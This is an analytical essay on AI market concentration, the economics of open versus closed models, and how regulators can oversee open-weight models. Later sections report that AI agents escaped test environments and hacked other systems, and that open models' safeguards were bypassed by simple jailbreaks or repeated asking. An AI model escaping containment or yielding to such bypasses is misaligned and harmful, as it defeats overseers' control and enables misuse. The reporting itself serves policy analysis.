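*Old Moats for New Models*, a 2024 paper by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, predicted a concentrated market. They started from the economist David Teece's idea that an inventor keeps the profits either by preventing imitation or by controlling the complementary assets needed to sell the invention. They doubted that AI developers could prevent imitation for long, so they expected control of these assets to determine who profits. Their list includes benchmarks and systems for running finished models, as well as the computing power, data and safety expertise already mentioned. They expected the owners of these assets to confine newcomers to building applications, as Apple and Google do on phones.

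Predictions of concentration were right, but owning the assets did not guarantee success. Google had nearly all of them, and its share of business spending still fell to 9%. Anthropic, founded in 2021, got much of what it needed from large companies. Amazon invested $8 billion in it and sold it computing power. Several cloud companies compete to supply AI developers, so none of them can easily keep a promising developer out, whereas Apple alone decides which apps most iPhones can install.

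Newcomers have not been safe in applications either. Spending on the AI developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, according to Menlo Ventures. Spending on other companies' coding tools grew 2.9-fold, to $10 billion.

Azoulay and colleagues allowed for one exception, a "rogue" technology giant that opens its models to help its other products or to weaken its competitors. Meta did this until April 2026. It has since returned to open releases, but not with its best model. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reports that in October Meta released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed, then published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, three days later. Patience adds that Meta has no cloud business or business sales force to sell Muse Wonder. These are the kind of missing assets Azoulay and colleagues had in mind.

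In *From open internet to open intelligence* (Brookings, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, describes how today's largest platforms grew on the Internet's open standards and then built closed services on top of them. He warns that the same companies will do this again in AI through their control of data, computing power and models, unless governments stop them.

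Android and the Linux-based cloud both support his account of the past. But the two leading sellers of AI models, OpenAI and Anthropic, are not among those older companies, which profit indirectly. Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI has to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion*.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) predicts nearly the opposite of concentration among model developers. It argues that training very large models no longer protects a company from competition, because open models have caught up, and that value will move to companies that combine models into applications. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost under $6 million to train. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) points out that this figure excludes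 earlier research and experiments.

So far, the frontier developers have gained instead, with their share of business spending on AI products and services rising from 50% to 69% in a year. Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of the combined revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, which was about $80 billion a year. Hwang notes that this comparison excludes listed companies such as Google and Microsoft, as well as start-ups that rent out chips. But it does include many of the application companies that Grogan expected to gain.

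Grogan could still be right about profits. The Decoder reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spend over $30 billion more a year than they take in, mostly because of training. Patience argues that open models can limit what closed developers charge without winning much of the market. The start-up Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. The mere possibility of such a move can force a developer to offer a discount.

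### When compulsory openness raises fees

A government might try to reduce concentration by requiring developers to open their models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, show how this could backfire. Their theory covers two periods:

1. An established developer sets a fee for each use of its AI model. It also decides how much to publish, from documentation and tools to the weights themselves.
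2. A customer adapts the AI model for an application. A lower fee or more openness makes it worthwhile to adapt it further, and people use a better application more.
3. Through this use, the customer learns how to work with that particular AI model, which makes later adaptation cheaper.
4. In the second period, a competitor offers another AI model at a low fee. Some of what the first developer published also makes the competitor's model easier to adapt.
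5. The customer chooses whichever AI model is more profitable.

Openness helps the first developer by increasing use, but it also helps the competitor. The developer keeps its customer if:

k × use in the first period ≥ openness in the first period

Here k measures how much each unit of experience reduces the cost of staying. The developer has three strategies:

- **Harvest:** charge a high fee, open the AI model fully and let the customer leave in the second period.
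- **Defend:** charge the high fee but limit openness enough to keep the customer.
- **Dominate:** charge a low fee, so that the customer gains enough experience to stay even though the AI model is fairly open.

The researchers illustrate this with a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. The table applies their formulas to these values and sets k to 0.26.

| | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
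|---|---|---|---|
| Fee in the first period | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Openness in the first period | 1.5 | 0.48 | 1.41 |
| Use in the first period | 3.1 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Use in the second period | 14.1 | 8.3 | 13.6 |
| Supplier in the second period | Competitor | First developer | First developer |
| First developer's total profit | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.5 |

The developer earns most from Dominate. Harvest would pay better if k were below about 0.19, because the customer would then gain too little from experience to be worth keeping. Between 0.19 and 0.24, Defend would pay best.

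Now suppose the government requires openness of 1.5. Even at the low fee, the customer's experience is worth only 1.46, so the customer will leave for the competitor. The developer no longer has a reason to charge little now to earn more later, so it raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. Use falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second. Total welfare (the companies' profits plus the users' benefits) falls by about 3%.

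Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap. With their illustrative values, the rule lowers welfare only in a narrow range, when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267 (the highest value their analysis allows). If k is 0.25, the rule raises welfare by 6%. It also raises welfare when a developer would otherwise choose Defend, and changes nothing under Harvest.

The trap can disappear if customers can apply what they have learned to a competitor's AI model. Their experience then gives them less reason to stay, so the developer has less reason to charge a low fee in the first place. Common connectors such as MCP probably let customers transfer more of this experience. The theory also assumes that competing AI models are about equally capable. It therefore fits Alibaba, which publishes Qwen models and sells a service that runs them, better than it fits a developer whose model can do work that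 others can't.

The same theory suggests that a merger between an AI developer and a company that builds an application on its model can help users. The merger removes the fee one pays the other, so they adapt the model more, but it also ties the application to one supplier. The gain outweighs the loss only if experience with a particular model is valuable enough. This matters for coding, where AI developers increasingly sell the application themselves.

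### How investors reacted to open releases

Two studies use financial markets to infer what investors expected from open models. Taboga compares share prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, both Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
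| Alphabet, Google's owner | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | Not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | Not available | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not available | −35.1% |

The American market as a whole fell by the same amount after the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, but different companies lost most. R1 was unusually cheap, and investors apparently concluded that AI would need fewer chips. K3 cost nearly as much as some closed models, so it mainly hurt companies selling similar models, such as MiniMax and Zhipu, which had little else to sell. Alibaba, which also develops AI models but has other large businesses, lost only 0.7%.

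These are raw price changes, and Taboga does not claim that the releases caused them. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were worried about chip makers and the war with Iran. But general bad news can hardly explain why Zhipu lost a third of its value while Alibaba barely moved. Investors can also be wrong. The fear of falling demand for chips did not come true, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. And Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

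In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studies how American government bond yields, the return investors get for lending, moved around 47 AI releases from late 2022 to 2025. Of these releases, 23 were open and 24 closed. He follows yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. His regression removes the general trend and estimates the usual movement on each of these days, separately for open and closed releases.

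Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The statistical evidence for this difference is strong, but the evidence for the rise alone is weaker. Björkegren found no consistent difference when he instead divided the releases by the models' performance, distance from the frontier or country of origin.

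One possible explanation is that open models allow many more companies to invest in AI. Google can pay for its investments from profits, but smaller firms may have to borrow, which would push interest rates up. Investors might also expect faster growth, or greater danger, from open models. The data can't separate these explanations.

The periods around releases also overlap, a weakness that more careful statistics can only partly fix. Forty-seven periods of 31 trading days total 1,457 days, about twice the number in the sample, so an average day belongs to two releases. The regression depends on the assumption that their effects add together. Björkegren also looked at the shares of large American technology companies, a more direct test of who gains from open models. These shares did worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates were too imprecise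 to be conclusive.

### Costs that return with every model

The 2016 Linux kernel is still useful to programmers improving Linux today. AI developers can also reuse their data and methods, but they repeat much of the spending for each new generation of models. Grogan collects estimates that training cost about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4 million to $5 million for GPT-3, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. GPT-5 needed less computing for its first stage of training than GPT-4.5, so costs do not have to rise with every generation.

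Recurring costs make it hard for an open project to rely on occasional contributions. A company that gave away an excellent model in 2024 has to pay again to have a good one in 2026. This is the main reason to doubt that open models will repeat Linux's success.

But recurring costs also weaken the leaders. Microsoft could rely on 70,000 existing applications while it worked on the next version of Windows. A closed AI model loses much of its advantage within months, when open models match it, so its developer has little time to recover the cost of building it. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend $1.70 on using AI models for every dollar spent developing them. If frontier developers receive 69% of that $1.70, they take in about $1.17 per dollar of development, before paying for the chips that serve their customers. They can't afford to charge much less, and they have to keep persuading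 investors to cover the shortfall.

### Can an entrant still catch up?

AI developers can also use their own models to build the next ones. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

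When research speeds up, the same delay leaves a wider gap in capability. The best open models were recently about four months and 8 points behind closed models on Epoch AI's index. If they stayed four months behind while closed models improved twice as fast, the gap would grow to 16 points.

No product in the earlier cases helped its maker this much in building the next one. A better version of Windows, for example, did little to help Microsoft write its successor. Competitors can also use AI for research, including the leaders' public models, so a leader's special advantage comes from the time it spends using a model that nobody else can buy. If developers start keeping their best models private for a year instead of a few months, entrants will find it much harder to catch up.

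Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than additional computing power has, which gives entrants some reason for hope. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

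Suppose an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million. If better algorithms cut the necessary computing to a quarter every year, an entrant using year-old methods would need about $560 million to train an equally good model, which dozens of companies could afford.

Finding the algorithms is harder. Researchers have to test many ideas, often at large scale, and most fail. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Much of this computing will serve customers, but even a small fraction would be enough for an enormous number of experiments.

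Kaplan's finding therefore helps imitators more than it helps companies that want to lead. An imitator needs only the methods that worked, and it can learn them from papers, former employees of other developers and distillation. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips, which suggests that most methods spread. The companies that have reached the frontier itself are either very rich, like Google and Meta, or backed by companies that are.

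### A forecast for each layer

The market for frontier models is likely to grow increasingly different from the market for cheaper models a few months behind them. In the first, customers pay for work that only the best model can do, and a few developers can charge for it. The second looks more like the market for Linux on servers, since many hosts can sell the same product. The forecasts below are for the end of 2028.

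| Layer | Forecast | Condition | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia supplies less than half of new computing capacity, and Google and Amazon gain most of what it loses | TSMC can make enough of their chips | Nvidia still supplies over 60% |
| Cloud | The three largest companies keep 55% to 65% of the market | Customers want AI near their existing data | Their combined share falls below 50% |
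| Frontier models | The index for business spending stays above 2,500 | The best closed models stay months ahead | The index falls below 1,800, or open models receive over 25% of spending |
| Cheaper models | Open models process most tokens on services such as OpenRouter | Companies or governments keep paying to train them | Their share stays below 40% for six months |
| Agent protocols | MCP or a compatible successor remains free to use | No single assistant wins most users | A leading assistant drops it or charges services to connect |
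| Applications | AI developers receive most of the spending on coding tools, and independent firms lead in several specialised fields | Independent firms can still buy the best models | Independent firms pass half of coding, or lead in no large field |

The cloud forecast is the safest because the three leaders' combined share has been stable. The chip forecast depends mainly on manufacturing, since the largest buyers already have the software to use chips from several companies.

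The forecast for frontier models doesn't depend on which companies lead, since Google or Meta could replace OpenAI without making the market less concentrated. The forecast would be wrong if improvements became too small for customers to notice, because they would then choose the cheapest adequate model, as Grogan expects. But if AI speeds up the leaders' research much more than everyone else's, one developer could move far ahead, and the index could rise towards the level of Windows in the 1990s.

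The forecast for cheaper models is the least certain, because it depends on a few sponsors. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba could all keep their next models closed, as Meta did with Muse Wonder. Closed developers already sell cheap models that are good enough to replace the open ones. Nvidia has the strongest reason to release new open models if the others stop, because it sells chips.

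## What openness does to oversight

Regulators also face a market split between a few frontier developers and many sellers of cheaper models. Their oversight leverage is how much they can change what developers and users do, given the firms and inputs they can reach. They can influence 95% of business spending on AI models by dealing with three firms. But an open-weight model may have dozens of hosts, and anyone with enough chips can run a private copy that no regulator knows about.

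### How quickly a government can stop a closed model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026).

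The United States had applied export controls to AI chips but never to a model, according to Lawfare, a national-security law publication. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. By July, the government was deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to ChinaTechNews (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026), although a White House official denied that it approves releases.

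These cases are good evidence that a government can act quickly against a closed model, but not that it will act carefully. The June order cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking, yet it also cut off customers who used the models for defence. Within days, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as available across borders. Although GLM-5.2 was weaker than the models Anthropic had switched off, no government could shut it down.

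### What closed developers can keep to themselves

A concentrated industry has more money to spend on influencing its regulators. In July 2026 David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic was lobbying to hamstring its Chinese competitors. Anthropic denied it. But open models have rich supporters too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang led the campaign against restricting them, and Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April was almost five times Anthropic's in the third quarter.

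Closed developers can also keep a strong model inside the company. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this with future frontier models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company's employees could still use it for research, and an agent could still escape from a test environment.

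Outsiders can't test a closed model unless its developer lets them. Even when Anthropic gave METR access, Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish.

Even a released closed model can be hard to inspect. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish measuring the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.7 because Claude refused so many tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none. Claude's safeguards were much better, but they also prevented an outside measurement of what it could do without them. A regulator with the right powers could demand a version that doesn't refuse.

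### Weights that nobody can recall

A closed developer can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that an open release permanently ends these options. Closed models have weak safeguards too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", general ways around safeguards, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the two companies can repair their models for every user.

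Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others had found similar weaknesses in other open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, for example, AISI could usually get it to comply just by asking a few more times.

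A developer can instead try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The model's predecessor scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest. Users can also fine-tune the model on the missing material, though this takes more effort than repeating a question.

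Open weights help overseers in other ways. Researchers can study the model's internal workings and test the exact version people run, and the developer can't change it during the test. Defenders can run it privately on sensitive systems, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

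One experiment with GLM-5.3 supports Papadatos's worry. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers could reduce this risk without controlling any model by delivering updates faster.

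### How far open models trail in hacking

AISI tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on simulated company networks, including one that requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete that attack.

GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. On the long attack, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

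The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI later found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and its joint test with AISI put Kimi K3 about six months behind closed models, according to a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations. Lee and Barry (2026), who tested GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI, give the longest recent estimate of the lag in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

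| Open model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | CAISI and AISI | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ, so the rise from four months to six or seven doesn't necessarily mean that open developers are falling further behind. But two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models could repeat those advances.

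Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview had "now arrived". Their evidence is that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks without help, but that doesn't make it equally good at hacking.

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a well-protected company. But repeated attempts are cheap. A full run of DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.19 at its developer's prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5.

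The capability lag gives defenders time to prepare. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The benefit depends on how many of them the software's owners fixed before similar open models appeared.

### When a rule delays only closed models

Suppose a closed developer finishes a model, and an open model matches it four months later. During those four months, people can use that capability only through a company that monitors them. Now suppose a new rule requires two months of testing before a closed model is released but doesn't cover open models.

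| Situation | Closed release | Open model matches it | Safeguarded access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months |
| Rule, open developers progress independently | Month 2 | Month 4 | 2 months |
| Rule, open developers learn from the released model | Month 2 | Month 6 | 4 months |

If open developers work independently, the rule halves the period of safeguarded access, from four months to two. If they need the released model's answers to train their own models, the rule delays them too, and the period stays at four months. The actual period is probably between these two figures. If half of the delay carried over to open developers, it would be three months.

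Closed developers are also trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic says its new defences cut the reasoning that customers could extract from Claude by 90% to 99%, as Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. If such defences work, open developers will depend less on closed releases, so delaying those releases will slow them less. But open developers may also fall further behind. If their lag grew to six months, a two-month delay would still leave four months of safeguarded access.

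Defenders need not lose time if they can use the closed model during its testing, as Glasswing's members did with Mythos Preview. A rule could require this early access. It would help the organisations given access, but these might not include a small hospital.

### Where a regulator can act

A regulator that can't recall a model's weights can still act on the companies around the model. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open weights only if they are applied at the right points in the supply chain.

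| Point of control | What a regulator can enforce | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Export licences, limits on who may buy | Chips already sold or smuggled |
| Cloud hosts | Identity checks, refusal to run a model | Private servers and foreign hosts |
| Developers | Tests, incident reports, fines, withdrawal of closed models | Open weights after release |
| Model-hosting sites | Removal of a model's files | Copies on other sites |
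| App stores | Removal of an app, disclosure of its model | Websites and private software |
| Large buyers | Purchasing rules for agencies and contractors | Everyone else |

Chip controls affect a developer's next model, not the ones already public. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports a White House official's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputes. According to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*, the Commerce Department was formally investigating how Chinese firms, including Moonshot, had used such chips. If the accusation is true, the controls didn't stop Moonshot from training Kimi K3, though they may have made the training slower and more expensive.

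Governments have more leverage over released models through the cloud companies that host them. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips, so most people who want to misuse it would have to rent them or find a host. The three largest cloud companies have 61% of the cloud market. In 2024 the US government proposed making cloud companies identify foreign customers and report large training runs, but the rule never took effect. According to The Decoder, officials more recently considered an order that would make American hosts of Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability for harm. Such an order would push careful customers towards well-run hosts, but criminals could use a foreign host or a smaller model.

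Removing a model from Hugging Face would inconvenience ordinary users more than determined ones. In a Tech Policy Press article that favours safety reviews for open models, the AI reporter Tony Peng gives the main objection, that published weights spread around the world within minutes. Peng thinks an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The article argues in response that reviews have no force unless a government can ban models that fail them.

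Both arguments have some merit because they concern different aims. A ban that removed Chinese models from American clouds and products would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers and the sales lost to them, but it would do much less to stop a foreign criminal from using the weights.

American law also limits how far the government can control open models. Export rules generally don't apply to information that anyone can freely obtain. The Biden administration introduced export controls on model weights in January 2025, but Just Security notes that these covered only closed models, and the Trump administration soon abandoned them. Courts might also treat weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unsettled but recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections anyway.

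Purchasing rules are legally simpler, because a government can choose what it buys. The OSI order failed partly because agencies could buy the required software and keep using TCP/IP. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill introduced in October 2026, would instead make federal agencies remove covered Chinese models from their existing systems. It would also stop them from buying American software built on those models.

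The Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 would extend a similar ban to "derivative models" made through fine-tuning, merging or distillation. That could be hard to enforce, because a buyer can't easily tell which models a supplier used to build its own. Neither bill had become law by mid-October, according to Zhou, but suppliers may avoid Chinese models anyway to protect future government sales.

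### European and Californian law

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine their developers, The Next Web reported that month. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on requiring developers to publish and report information. Both laws identify the models that need the most attention by how much computation was used to train them.

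| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Developers above the threshold with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and critical incidents |
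| Open weights | Some exemptions below the systemic-risk level | No exemption |
| Internal-only models | Largely outside the rules | Regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

For a company with Anthropic's reported revenue of $65 billion a year, the largest European fine would be almost $2 billion. The largest Californian fine would equal about eight minutes of its revenue. A small open developer faces a maximum fine of €15 million in Europe, which might bankrupt it, but the money would be difficult to collect if the developer had no European business.

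The AI Act exempts developers whose licences allow free use, modification and sharing from preparing only some of the technical documents required of others. They must still respect copyright law and summarise their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so it probably doesn't cover the strongest open models.

Oversight of open models is weakest after release. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw its model from the European market, but this doesn't delete the copies people already have. Its 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new developer only if the changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it will rarely have a developer's duties.

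The AI Act also deals mainly with models on the market. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a developer could avoid much of the law by never releasing its strongest model. SB 53 handles this better on paper because it requires large developers to periodically tell the state about catastrophic risks from internal use, but the state has to rely on the developers' own assessments.

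Computing thresholds are also becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Suppose a model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025, and better algorithms reduced the computing needed to match it by three-quarters each year. An equally capable model would take 10²⁶ operations in 2026, 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and about 6 × 10²⁴ in 2028. The total would fall to California's threshold after one year and below Europe's after three.

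Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. So some of the best models may already fall outside SB 53's duty to report on each new frontier model.

Both laws allow for changes. The Commission can adjust its threshold or classify a model below it as a systemic risk. A California agency must recommend updates every year from 2027, though legislators would have to adopt them. Lowering the threshold alone would bring more university projects and small companies under the law. Capability tests would identify dangerous models more accurately, but somebody has to run the tests before anyone knows which models the rules should cover.

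### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). In the eleven days between, people in Washington argued over whether to restrict Chinese open models.

In 2025, a US government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts business with foreign companies. The administration held off because it was wary of worsening tensions, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Kimi K3 revived these plans. Officials considered sanctions, the blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with makers of Chinese open models, according to The Decoder. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that critics feared these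 measures would secure the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 24 July, 25 companies published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). They wanted the United States to build its own open models instead. None of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to James (2026) in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. They included chip makers, cloud companies and software firms, which can all profit when models are cheap. OpenAI was not on the original list, but four days later ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) counted it among the letter's supporters, so it may have joined in between.

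Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the day Kimi K3's weights came out. He denied ever seeking a ban on open models and proposed mandatory safety tests for open and closed models before release, stronger chip controls and action against distillation. He refused to sign the letter partly because it said open weights make safeguards easier to develop. The tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 mostly support his objection, although outsiders can add separate filters to an open model.

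These proposals would also help Anthropic's business, but people without that interest have made similar ones. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests letting any model onto the American market once it passes tests for risks such as hacking and bioweapons. Such a rule would effectively ban an open model that failed. Moonshot could also ignore the tests and publish its weights in China, and American regulators could then control the model mainly through its hosts and buyers.

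The administration chose neither a ban nor mandatory tests. Its August framework lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-October they had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, though they still could. The review therefore leaves out open models, which nobody can recall after release, and covers only closed models, which the government could already stop within hours.

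China's government has more direct power over Moonshot and Z.ai because it can stop them before they publish, but it has not settled on a policy. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping called for both more open-source AI and "security and controllability" in a July speech. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. If Beijing adopted them, American companies could keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded but might not get the next ones.
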